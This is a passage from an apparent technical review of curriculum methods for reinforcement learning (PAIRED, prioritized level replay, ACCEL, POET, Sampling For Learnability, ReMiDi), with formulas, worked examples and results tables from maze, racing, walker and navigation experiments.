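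Those runs with 25 walls lasted 250 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the original work, so PAIRED's slow teacher had less time to adapt. Even so, the original results don't show how much of the benefit came from the regret teacher and how much from practising among more walls.

The evidence that regret beats minimax is stronger, because the two teachers could build the same mazes and differed mainly in their reward. A second experiment, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, supports the same conclusion. In this experiment, a level is a series of extra twisting forces on the robot's joints. The teacher chooses the forces based only on the time step, not on how the robot is moving, and applies the same ones to the protagonist and antagonist.

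Dennis and colleagues raised the limit on these forces from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimax teacher drove the student's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's teacher kept the task feasible without needing a limit, because it gets no reward for forces that defeat both students. PAIRED's student also performed better when the robot's mass and the friction changed.

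### How training goes wrong

The teacher has a harder learning problem than either student. In the original mazes, it makes 52 choices before it receives a single reward, so it learns little about which walls helped. The same maze can also earn a different reward later, because both students have changed. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues list both problems, along with the huge number of possible levels, among the main reasons PAIRED performs worse than its theory predicts.

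A small change in how the teacher builds mazes can stop it from learning. Dennis and colleagues tried a teacher that went through the grid square by square, leaving each square empty or placing a wall, the goal or the student there. The average solved route was about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the usual version. They suspect that the untrained teacher produced mostly impossible mazes, which teach the students nothing and produce no regret for the teacher to learn from.

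A teacher that does start learning can settle too early on a few designs. Mediratta and colleagues measured this with entropy, which reflects how widely the teacher spreads its choices. When the teacher could place up to 25 walls in a maze, its entropy fell sharply and it began to build nearly empty mazes. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild cycle in which the teacher's reward fell as the protagonist adapted, then rose again when the teacher found another design on which the two students performed differently.

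The clearest failure came in a car-racing game, where the teacher sets 12 points that define a closed track and the students drive from images. According to Jiang and colleagues, the teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks became simpler during training. By the end, the protagonist couldn't drive even the game's original, easier tracks. Mediratta and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that after 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, though the antagonist drove them well.

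The teacher was doing what its reward favoured. The reward is highest for the easiest level that separates the students, and the theory assumes that the protagonist will then learn that level, so the teacher has to move on. If the protagonist doesn't learn it, the teacher can keep collecting the same reward on a trivial track. The reward depends on the difference between two particular students, which may be a poor measure of how useful the level is as practice.

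The antagonist can also fail as a yardstick by getting stuck. Anything beyond its ability then has an estimated regret near zero, however solvable it is, so the mazes stop getting harder. Dennis and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. One used a population of students and calculated regret as the best student's return minus the population's average. The other, Flexible PAIRED, used two students and treated whichever did better as the antagonist. If their returns are x and y, the same formula gives:

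max(x, y) − (x + y)/2 = |x − y|/2

The teacher's reward is half the gap, whichever student is ahead. Both alternatives produced less complex mazes than the original method and did worse on the test mazes, although students trained with them still sometimes solved Labyrinth and Maze. Dennis and colleagues suspect performance fell because the teacher could no longer coordinate with one fixed antagonist. The result may not hold for other tasks. Jaques and Dennis describe later work on filling in web pages, in which an improved, flexible version of PAIRED succeeded on 75% of test tasks, about four times the rate of the best competing curriculum.

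### Repairs to the trained teacher

Mediratta and colleagues tested fixes for the two main failures, a teacher that repeats a few designs and a protagonist that falls behind. To reduce repetition, they gave the teacher and both students an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied choices. Jiang and colleagues, whose maze settings they used, had set this bonus to zero.

To help the protagonist catch up, they used behavioural cloning, which trains one policy to imitate another. During training, they penalised the protagonist more the further its action probabilities moved from the antagonist's. The antagonist can serve as a demonstrator because it has already solved the levels the protagonist struggles with. In one-way cloning only the protagonist imitates, and in two-way cloning each student imitates the other.

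They tested the racing students on copies of 20 Formula One tracks and averaged the results over ten training runs. They tested the maze students on 12 mazes and averaged over five runs. The wall budget was always 25 in one maze setting and varied at random from 0 to 60 in the other. The last row gives the best result from the methods described in the next section, which select or edit random levels instead of training a teacher.

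| Method | Racing: average return | Mazes, 25 walls: solve rate | Mazes, 0–60 walls: solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| No trained teacher | 531 | 64% | 61% |

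The entropy bonus alone helped in all three settings, so much of PAIRED's poor record in these comparisons seems to come from the default of zero. In the original work, Dennis and colleagues tuned the bonus and chose zero for the runs that measured complexity, but used a bonus in the runs they tested on new mazes. Cloning helped less consistently. Adding two-way cloning to the bonus raised the racing score from 498 to 641, the best result of any method, but lowered the solve rate in both kinds of maze. Mediratta and colleagues note that the two students already performed about equally well in the 25-wall mazes, so the antagonist had little to gain from copying. Copying probably also made the students more alike, which would shrink the gap that the teacher's reward depends on.

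The comparison is somewhat biased toward the repairs, because Mediratta and colleagues chose the repairs' settings using three tracks and three mazes that also appear in the final tests, while plain PAIRED kept its default settings.

They also replaced the trained teacher with a program that randomly edits earlier levels, and chose which levels to keep by the gap between the two students. Students trained this way solved 50% of attempts in the 0–60 setting. With one-way cloning added, they solved 79% in a later set of ten runs, compared with 75% for ACCEL, an established level-editing method that trains a single student. ACCEL had scored only 61% in the earlier set of five runs, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that either method is better.

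None of these repairs guarantees convergence. Monette and colleagues get such a guarantee by giving the teacher a much simpler job. They start from a fixed set of levels, and the teacher learns only a list of probabilities y, one for each level. With x for the student's weights and s(x) for the list of the student's regrets, the game is:

min over x, max over y of [ y · s(x) + αH(y) ]

H(y) is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, and α is a positive number that sets how much entropy counts. For any fixed student, the entropy term gives the teacher exactly one best list of probabilities and no other local maxima. If the teacher also learns much faster than the student, training provably gets close to a point where neither can gain by making a small change. This result is local, so it doesn't guarantee that the student's worst-case regret is as small as possible.

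The proof also requires regret scores, which are rarely available exactly. Monette and colleagues relaxed several of the proof's assumptions in their experiments and scored levels by how much the student's results varied, a measure the proof doesn't cover. That version beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

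## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL: teachers that select and edit levels

PAIRED needs a trained teacher to build its levels and a second student to show that a solution exists. Prioritized level replay needs neither. A program generates levels at random, the student plays them, and a fixed formula scores each level by how far the results differed from the student's predictions. The student then practices the high-scoring levels again. ACCEL, a later method, also makes small random changes to those levels. Both methods train better students than PAIRED on most shared tests, so a useful curriculum doesn't seem to require a teacher that learns.

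### Replaying the levels that surprise the student

Training on randomly generated levels usually gives every level the same chance of appearing, although what a student can learn from a level depends on what the student can already do. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) changes only the order of the levels. The method does not control how the environment generates levels and only needs to be able to return to one, which it does by storing the random seed that produced it.

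Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. After the episode, it updates that level's score. (Implementations usually do this for a batch of levels in parallel, as Jiang notes.)

The score comes from a by-product of training. Besides its policy, the student learns a value function V(s), which predicts the return still to come from state s. After each step, the error in this prediction is:

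δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A positive error means that the step went better than the student predicted. To score a moment in the episode, the program adds up the errors from that moment to the end, with less weight on later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is a second discount setting between 0 and 1. The original score is the average size of Aₜ over the episode, ignoring its sign. Later versions often use the positive value loss, which replaces negative sums with zero:

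positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

Suppose an episode has three steps with prediction errors of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and that γλ is 0.9. The sums are easiest to compute backwards from the last step, where the sum is 0.6. At the second step it is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74, and at the first it is 0 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666. The average of the three is about 0.67. If the last error had been −0.6, all three sums would have been negative. The original score would then be about 0.42 and the positive value loss would be 0, so only the original score would raise the replay priority of a level where the agent did worse than predicted.

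Jiang and colleagues expected the student's prediction errors to be largest on levels at the edge of its ability. The student always fails levels that are far too hard and succeeds on levels it has mastered, and it learns to predict both results, so its errors on these levels are small. Its errors are largest on levels in between, where its results keep changing. If this is correct, a program that replays levels with large errors will follow the student's progress without an outside measure of difficulty.

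The program ranks the levels by score and gives each one a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β), where a smaller β concentrates practice on the top of the list. But a score describes the student as it was when it last played the level. To keep scores from going out of date, the program reserves a share ρ of its replays for levels chosen by staleness, the number of episodes since the level last appeared:

chance of replay = (1 − ρ) × share by score + ρ × share by staleness

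Here is how this works for three invented levels, with β and ρ both set to 0.3.

| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Share by score | Share by staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89% | 10% | 65% |
| 2 | 30 | 9% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 60 | 2% | 60% | 20% |

The third level is more likely to return than the second because its score is older.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on new ones. Replay raised the average test return by 28% compared with choosing levels evenly, with statistically significant gains in 10 games. The gains appeared only when the program used both scores and staleness.

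Prioritized Level Replay also tested whether a curriculum would emerge in two families of grid mazes whose difficulty was known, for instance from the number of rooms. The program was not given this information, but it chose harder levels as training went on. In the harder family, it took about 4,000 updates to find a useful order. A student trained with the program on 6,000 levels from that family got a higher average test return than one that sampled evenly from all of the roughly 4 billion possible levels. The evidence for rising difficulty is weaker than the evidence for better results because it comes from one randomly selected run per family.

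*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still use this sampling rule, which mixes scores with staleness.

### Why training on less data can help

Prioritized level replay began as a practical method with no theory behind it. The following year, Jiang and colleagues supplied a theory in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They split the teacher's job between a generator that makes new levels and a curator that chooses which old levels to replay. Their framework, dual curriculum design, covers several methods that look quite different.

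| Method | Generator | Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random | None |
| PAIRED | Trained to increase estimated regret | None |
| Prioritized level replay | Random | Replays levels with high scores |
| REPAIRED | PAIRED's trained teacher | Replays levels with high scores |

Suppose that a share p of the student's training comes from a curator that maximises exact regret and the rest comes from random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within this distance of the smallest possible:

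2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p)

If returns run from 0 to 1, the distance is at most 0.1 when p is 0.95 and at most 1 when p is 0.5. The second guarantee is worthless because regret here can never exceed 1.

The random levels do harm because the student also tries to score well on them. A simplified version of the proof's example, with p at 0.5, has two special levels and many ordinary ones. Each of two specialist policies earns 1 on its own special level and 0 everywhere else. A student that chooses evenly between them has a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. Each of two generalist policies earns 0.52 on one special level, 0 on the other and 0.26 on every ordinary level. When half of the training levels are random, either generalist averages 0.26 and either specialist about 0.25. The student therefore switches to choosing evenly between the generalists, and its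 worst-case regret rises to 0.74.

Given the formula, one remedy is to set p to 1. In Robust PLR, the student still plays new levels so that the program can score them, but it learns only from replayed levels. When the buffer of stored levels is full, a new level replaces the one least likely to be replayed if the new level has a higher score. At equilibrium, the student then has a minimax regret policy, even though it discards its experience on new levels.

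Like PAIRED's proof, this one does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. It also assumes that the curator has access to the exact regret and can choose any level. In the maze experiments, the curator had only an estimate of regret and a buffer of 4,000 levels, out of more than 10²⁹ possible arrangements of 25 walls.

Jiang and colleagues tried two estimates of regret. One was the positive value loss. They preferred it to the original score, which can favour policies with highly variable results. The other, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the student's predictions with the best return it has ever had on the level:

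maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ [best return so far − V(sₜ)]

The maximum Monte Carlo score keeps a record of the student's success on a level even if the student later gets worse at it. "Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" used this score in the mazes and positive value loss in the car-racing game.

Agents were tested on eight new mazes, after training with 25 walls, and on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. PAIRED had done badly on both. Each figure is the average of ten training runs.

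| Method | Mazes: average return | Racing: average return |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| Original replay | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

In the racing game, Robust PLR outperformed the original method by a statistically significant margin, although its student received half as many updates. Its lead in the mazes was less clear after the same number of steps. Doubling Robust PLR's training to match the original method's number of student updates raised its average to 0.7 and made the lead significant.

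Adding replay to PAIRED, which gives REPAIRED, also prevented its worst failures, but REPAIRED did no better than random levels in the mazes and worse in the racing game. The curator worked better with a random generator than with a trained one. The random generator's mazes stayed about the same throughout training, but the mazes the curator chose had steadily longer routes to the goal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret in these environments may depend on only a few features of a level, which would make good levels easy to find by chance.

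Selecting levels makes less difference when random generation often produces good ones. With 50 walls and 500 million training steps, students trained on random levels solved nearly all of the test mazes, as did students trained with replay. The curator is most useful when the generator produces good levels occasionally, because if good levels hardly ever appear, there is almost nothing useful to select.

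### POET: evolving the terrain

Random search can't build on a good level once it has found one, whereas evolution can. In Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the levels are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has settings for the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the size of its stairs and the roughness of its ground. POET starts with one walker on flat ground and builds up a population of courses, each paired with its own walker. It repeats four steps:

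1. Make random changes to courses on which the paired walker scores at least 200.
2. Discard any new course on which a walker scores below 50 or above 300, and give priority to the most unusual of the rest.
3. Train each walker on its own course.
4. Test whether a walker from another course does better, and if so, replace the paired walker with a copy of it.

To test whether this detour was necessary, Wang and colleagues took three of POET's courses and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same learning algorithm. A walker had to score 230 to count as successful. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on the first course, 39.6 on the second and 13.6 on the third. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost 100 points if they fell over. POET's walkers, which passed 230 on all three courses, had trained on easier terrain first and in some cases used skills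 they had learned on a different course.

POET is an environment teacher that uses no opponent, and its courses get much harder over time. But each run used 256 processor cores, and the limits of 50 and 300 apply only to this game. POET also produces a collection of specialists rather than a single walker that can handle every course.

### ACCEL: small edits to useful levels

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined this kind of evolution with Robust PLR. They called the result ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It trains one student, and estimated regret takes the place of POET's hand-set limits. In the mazes, its main loop works like this:

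1. Choose a level from the buffer, by score and staleness.
2. Let the student play the level and learn from it.
3. Make five random edits to a copy, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
4. Let the student play the edited copy without learning from it.
5. Calculate the positive value loss of both levels.
6. Keep the edited copy if its score is high enough for the buffer.

About one time in five, the program instead draws a new level from a generator and scores it. The generator can be very simple. In the main maze experiments, it produced only empty rooms, so every wall in the curriculum came from an edit.

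ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly under small edits. If a level has high regret, levels that differ from it by a few walls should tend to have high regret too, so searching near it will find more high-regret levels than searching at random. The assumption fails for some edits, because one extra wall may seal off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. ACCEL scores each edited copy before the student trains on it, so a bad edit uses only one episode of play and the copy doesn't enter the buffer. In the mazes, ACCEL used 369 million steps to make 20,000 updates, while Robust PLR used 327 million.

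Edits can also teach the student something that the original level didn't. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look almost the same from the start. In one the goal lies to the left, in another the left-hand path is blocked, and in the third the student can approach the goal by going either up or left. A student that had memorised a route through one would have to explore again in the next.

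To check that difficulty kept pace with the student, the ACCEL paper tested copies of the student saved at four points in training on successive generations of the same maze. All four could solve generation 27. By generation 63, only the two later copies got a high return. In a wider sample of mazes, the earliest copy could reliably solve only those with few walls and short routes, while the latest solved almost all of them. This is better evidence than a rising wall count because it shows that the mazes became harder for earlier copies of the student and that later ones had learned to solve them.

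### How well ACCEL's students generalise

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the students on 12 unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method. ACCEL's overall solve rate was close to perfect, while that of Robust PLR, the next best method, was below 80%. They estimated an 80.2% probability that ACCEL would do better than Robust PLR on a new maze of the same kind.

The overall rate is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. Plain averages, which include the failures, are 90% for ACCEL, 71% for Robust PLR, 62% for random levels and 39% for PAIRED. ACCEL still averaged 88% when it started from random mazes instead of empty rooms, so most of its advantage here came from editing. The near-perfect figure is probably optimistic, since ACCEL did less well in later maze tests by Mediratta and colleagues.

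In a harder test, students trained on 15-by-15 grids had to solve 51-by-51 mazes, where an episode could last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL's students succeeded 53% of the time and Robust PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On 101-by-101 grids, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%, compared with 4% for both Robust PLR and random levels.

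ACCEL also did well with POET's walker, this time with eight settings for the terrain. Over five tests, its students achieved nearly 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times the figure for Robust PLR. Over a slightly larger set of tests, Robust PLR's average return was 103. Editing raised it to 141 when the levels began as random terrain, and to 203 when they began as easy terrain. More than half of ACCEL's lead therefore came from the researchers' decision to start with easy terrain. Without that decision, many of the random courses were too hard to teach anything, and students tended to learn to stand still.

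For a direct comparison with POET, Parker-Holder and colleagues used the original five settings. They called a course extremely challenging if it had high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground, as defined by thresholds from the POET work. The share of these courses in ACCEL's buffer grew throughout training, though ACCEL did not reward novelty and ran on a single graphics processor. In their introduction, they put ACCEL's simulated experience at under 0.05% of POET's, but in their results they put it at under 0.5%.

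Despite the saving, ACCEL did not match everything POET could do. On new, extremely challenging courses, its students succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for Robust PLR. On six courses modelled on POET's hardest, their average success rate ranged from 0% to 12%. This test was harsher than POET's own, because each POET walker had to master only one fixed version of its course, while ACCEL's students faced a new version every time. Still, ACCEL's buffer filled with difficult terrain much faster than its students learned to cross it reliably. POET remains the better choice for solving one very hard course, and ACCEL for training a walker that can handle many.

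### A teacher with no policy of its own

In the main versions of these methods, the teacher is a scoring formula, a list of levels and a source of random changes. No second network learns to build levels, so the teacher has no policy that the student could infer or that could develop goals.

Jiang and colleagues compare replay with fictitious self-play, in which a student plays past versions of its opponent. They liken each stored level to an old strategy of an opponent that builds levels. But a past opponent in Go still responds to the student's moves, and reading those responses can help the student win, whereas a stored maze does not respond during the episode. The student can only fit the distribution of levels that the buffer favours, and it can follow a wall without modelling whoever built the maze.

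Training the editor would again require a second policy alongside the student. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried this in the mazes, rewarding the editor with positive value loss. After a shorter training period, students trained with this editor solved 74% of attempts, compared with 79% for random edits and 58% when new random levels replaced edits. The difference between the two kinds of editing is within the noise of five runs, so it gives no reason to prefer the trained editor. They chose a trained editor for a small test with lava tiles, so random edits may not be best everywhere.

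The buffer keeps the highest-scoring levels, and ACCEL edits them to make new ones, so errors in the score can accumulate through selection alone, even though the teacher has no aims. Suppose a level ends in a coin flip that gives a reward of 1 or 0. Its regret is zero because no policy can influence the flip. A student that correctly predicts an average return of 0.5 will still do better than predicted half the time, which gives the level an average positive value loss of about 0.25. Maximum Monte Carlo gives it a score of 0.5, the difference between the best recorded return of 1 and the prediction. Neither score falls with practice, so the level can stay in the buffer indefinitely.

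Both estimates make the opposite error on levels that the student has never solved. Exact regret can rank a solvable level near the top when the student always fails it. The estimates put the same level near zero once the student has learned to expect failure, because they use only the student's own record, which can't distinguish the level from a sealed maze. PAIRED's antagonist could sometimes reveal the difference by solving the level first. Without an antagonist, the program has to wait until the student succeeds by luck or applies a skill learned on an easier level. Later measurements showed that these scores often track regret poorly even in ordinary mazes. This matters more for replay than for most methods because replay relies almost entirely on the score to choose what the student trains on.

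These methods also depend on how well they search for levels. Random generation becomes less likely to find a useful level as the number of settings grows and the student improves. Editing helps, but it works best from a simple starting level, and Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that levels that are easy for the student may be complicated to design. Their example is hide-and-seek, where even an easy level for a hider must include somewhere to hide.

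Editing can also narrow the curriculum. In the lava test, when the buffer was smaller and received no new random levels, most of its levels came to be descendants of ten originals, and students trained on them did worse on new levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues leave open whether larger environments would need a population with an explicit reward for novelty, as in *Enhanced POET* (2020), POET's successor. Replay has since worked at a much larger scale in XLand, and MAESTRO applies it to levels that, unlike these mazes, contain other players.

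## Sampling for learnability: do regret scores find the learning frontier?

Prioritized level replay and ACCEL both assume that a student's results surprise it most on levels at the edge of its ability. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *No Regrets* and found that it often failed. The methods mostly stored practice levels that the student had already mastered. A simpler teacher, which has the student try each candidate level many times and keeps those it solves about half the time, trained more reliable students.

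### What the regret scores pick out

The audit used JaxNav, in which a simulated robot has to drive to a goal across an 11-by-11-metre map full of obstacles. The robot senses distances with a laser scanner, can't stop or turn instantly and loses points if it hits something. Rutherford and colleagues took the best student that replay had produced in JaxNav and gathered 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across ten bands of solve rate, from never solved to always solved. They then had the student play these levels again and recorded the two usual regret scores, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo.

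They compared the scores with learnability, which they defined as p(1 − p), where p is the student's solve rate. Learnability is 0 for a level the student always or never solves, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the attempts succeed.

Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with solve rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside the learnable ones.

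Rutherford and colleagues also measured the levels that each method had stored. These figures are averages over the whole of training, from three runs.

| Levels | Average learnability | Average solve rate | Median solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
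| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Random levels selected for learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

By this measure, replay and ACCEL stored levels that were hardly more learnable than random ones, although a different student played the random levels. A buffer is bound to contain some mastered levels, because a level the student has just mastered stays there until another replaces it. But even the 50 highest-scoring levels had low learnability.

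Parker-Holder and colleagues showed that earlier copies of ACCEL's student failed on its later mazes, which is still good evidence that the mazes get harder. But levels can get harder and still be too easy for the current student, which then spends much of its practice on levels it can already solve.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's predictions cause the problem. Replay works as intended only if the student expects success on a mastered level and failure on an impossible one, but a student that sees little of its surroundings often can't tell which kind it is in. Suppose two levels look alike, and the student always solves one (a return of 1) and never solves the other (a return of 0). Its best prediction for both is 0.5. Its return is then 0.5 above the prediction on the mastered level and 0.5 below it on the other, so both regret scores are higher for the mastered level.

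*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), which proposes its own regret score, describes the same bias. The older scores exclude unsolvable levels by favouring levels where the student has succeeded, which in practice are levels where it succeeds nearly every time.

### Choosing levels by solve rate

The alternative that Rutherford and colleagues propose is Sampling For Learnability (SFL). In JaxNav with one robot, it works like this:

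1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Let the student play each one for 2,000 steps without learning from it.
3. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 100 highest.
4. Train the student on those levels for 50 updates, then start again.

The formula makes sense when the only reward is for reaching the goal. The student needs a success to learn from, which happens with probability p, and its solve rate can rise by at most 1 − p. The product, p(1 − p), is a rough estimate of the expected improvement.

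Measuring p takes a lot of extra play, but a graphics card can simulate thousands of levels at once. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with ACCEL and 98 with a version of ACCEL that learns only from stored levels. In a slower simulator the extra play could take much longer, which is why *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* looks for a score that needs fewer attempts.

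### A test of the worst cases

Earlier studies mostly tested students on a few levels designed by people, which can miss the levels where a student is weakest. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels, had each student play every level ten times, and picked out the α% on which that student did worst. They then had the student replay those levels and called its average solve rate in this second round the conditional value at risk, a standard name for the average outcome in the worst cases. Without the second round, bad luck in the first would also lower a student's result.

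With one robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar solve rates over the full set of levels, but SFL's students did better on their worst levels than students trained with replay, ACCEL or random levels. In the grid mazes, most methods performed about equally on the hand-designed tests, and SFL was again ahead on the worst cases. With four robots sharing a map, SFL came first on both random and hand-designed levels. It also beat replay and training on random levels in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of three million small grid games with different rules. The single-robot and maze results come from ten training runs per method, and the other two from five.

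Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain SFL's lead, since SFL had 60 tuning runs in JaxNav, compared with 90 for replay and 270 for ACCEL. The experimenters also swapped the scores between methods. Replay and ACCEL improved when they ranked levels by learnability, and SFL got worse when it used positive value loss.

Excluding the levels the student always or never solves accounts for only part of SFL's lead. A cruder version of SFL treated all levels with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good. It beat the established methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, but by less than p(1 − p) did. Two other versions excluded the same levels but ranked the rest differently. One favoured levels the student nearly always solved and did clearly worse than p(1 − p) in JaxNav. The other favoured levels the student rarely solved and did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

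Regret itself worked well when the experimenters could calculate it. In single-robot JaxNav, they removed every unsolvable level, which made regret close to 1 − p. A teacher that ranked the remaining levels by 1 − p matched SFL. Without the filter, it did badly because it prioritised unsolvable levels. This supports the theory behind regret teachers and suggests that the fault lies in how they estimate regret. However, the result comes from only one environment, and the version of SFL that struggled in XLand-Minigrid ranked levels in much the same way.

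SFL chose levels that did not look especially hard. In XLand-Minigrid, they had fewer rules than average throughout training. In JaxNav, they had slightly fewer walls than the levels from replay but required a lot of turning around corners, while ACCEL's levels had the most walls and required less intricate steering. Counting walls or rules is therefore a poor way to check whether a curriculum stays matched to its student's ability.

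### Where regret and learnability disagree

The table compares exact regret with learnability on six kinds of level, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Level | Regret | Learnability | Would practice help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | No |
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | No |
| Solved half the time, for lack of skill | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 1 | 0 | Possibly |
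| Decided by a coin flip in the environment | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| Goal on one of two sides, and the student has to guess | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |

A regret teacher would give top priority to a level the student has never solved, while a learnability teacher ignores it until the student first solves it. If success is the only reward, ignoring the level is usually sensible, since failed attempts alone teach the student little. The level becomes learnable once practice on easier levels lets the student solve it occasionally.

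The coin flip has a regret of 0, but its learnability stays at 0.25 forever, so SFL would keep choosing it, just as methods that use estimated regret scores do. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

A hidden goal can mislead both SFL and a regret teacher, even in a deterministic environment, because the student's guessing makes the outcome random. If the student stops guessing and always goes left, its solve rate becomes 1 when the goal is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. Learnability is then 0 for both levels, so SFL drops them, while a regret teacher switches to the level with the goal on the right, as with the two identical corridors described earlier.

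### Regret that no practice can remove

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the regret that remains in such cases irreducible. In their main example, the teacher can choose ordinary mazes or either of two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. The student gets 1 for picking the correct side of the T and −1 for picking the wrong one. It gets 0.9 for solving an ordinary maze and 0 for failing.

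The student can do no better than guess in the T-mazes, which earns 0 on average. A policy that knew the correct side would earn 1, so regret there is 1, while regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9. At equilibrium, a teacher that maximises exact regret therefore chooses only the T-mazes, each half the time. The student's policy is minimax regret because no policy can bring the worst regret below 1, yet the student may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

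Their remedy is to apply minimax regret in rounds:

1. Train the teacher and student to equilibrium.
2. Fix the student's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that could occur on the levels the teacher chose.
3. Remove those levels and repeat with the rest, changing only the behaviour that is still free.

In the example, the student learns in the first round to guess in the T-mazes. Ordinary mazes look different, so the student can learn them in the second round without changing how it guesses in the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy still has the smallest possible worst-case regret, and that no new round raises the worst regret on the remaining levels.

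ReMiDi, their practical version, keeps a separate buffer of levels for each round and runs a fixed number of rounds. The experiments compared it with Robust PLR, the form of replay that learns only from stored levels, and gave both methods exact regret. Each experiment with neural networks used ten runs. In the maze example, Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and its students did poorly on ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi's did better. The result was similar when the teacher could blindfold the student, although students that had trained almost entirely blindfolded could still solve many of the test mazes.

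A game with 64 levers gave a clearer result. One lever earns 1 and the others earn −1. The teacher decides whether the student can see which lever is correct, and all rewards are ten times larger when the answer is hidden. A student that has to guess then earns about −9.7 on average, when the best possible reward is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. Regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible. Replay therefore trained its students almost entirely on games with the answer hidden, and they failed even when they could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's students chose correctly whenever they could see the answer, and did as well as replay's students when they had to guess.

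In a final test with four simulated robot bodies, the teacher could choose between walking tasks and a guessing task with large rewards. Replay's average walking returns ranged from −50 to 126, while ReMiDi's ranged from 193 to 344.

Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that existing scores estimate regret too poorly for training to settle on levels with irreducible regret, so a more accurate score could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations can occur on which levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their environments, but it would be difficult in a large one.

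### Levels written as code

SFL can only select levels that its generator produces. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a language model to generate levels. The student plays Craftax, a survival game where it must gather materials, make tools and fight monsters as it descends to deeper floors. Each level is a Python program that sets the map, the starting equipment, some of the rules and a goal.

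The method, DiCode, starts from an earlier level that the student solves at least half the time. If that level already has variants, the student must solve them less than a quarter of the time. Among the levels that qualify, DiCode favours those with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the student's solve rates, then writes a new level. In one case, the student had become good at a level with a workstation and materials close by, so the model wrote a version without them and with a harder goal.

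A solve rate is informative only if the student is trying to reach the goal. Craftax gives small rewards for things like eating, and students collected these while ignoring the level's goal, which made easy levels look hard. The researchers therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's average return in the ordinary game.

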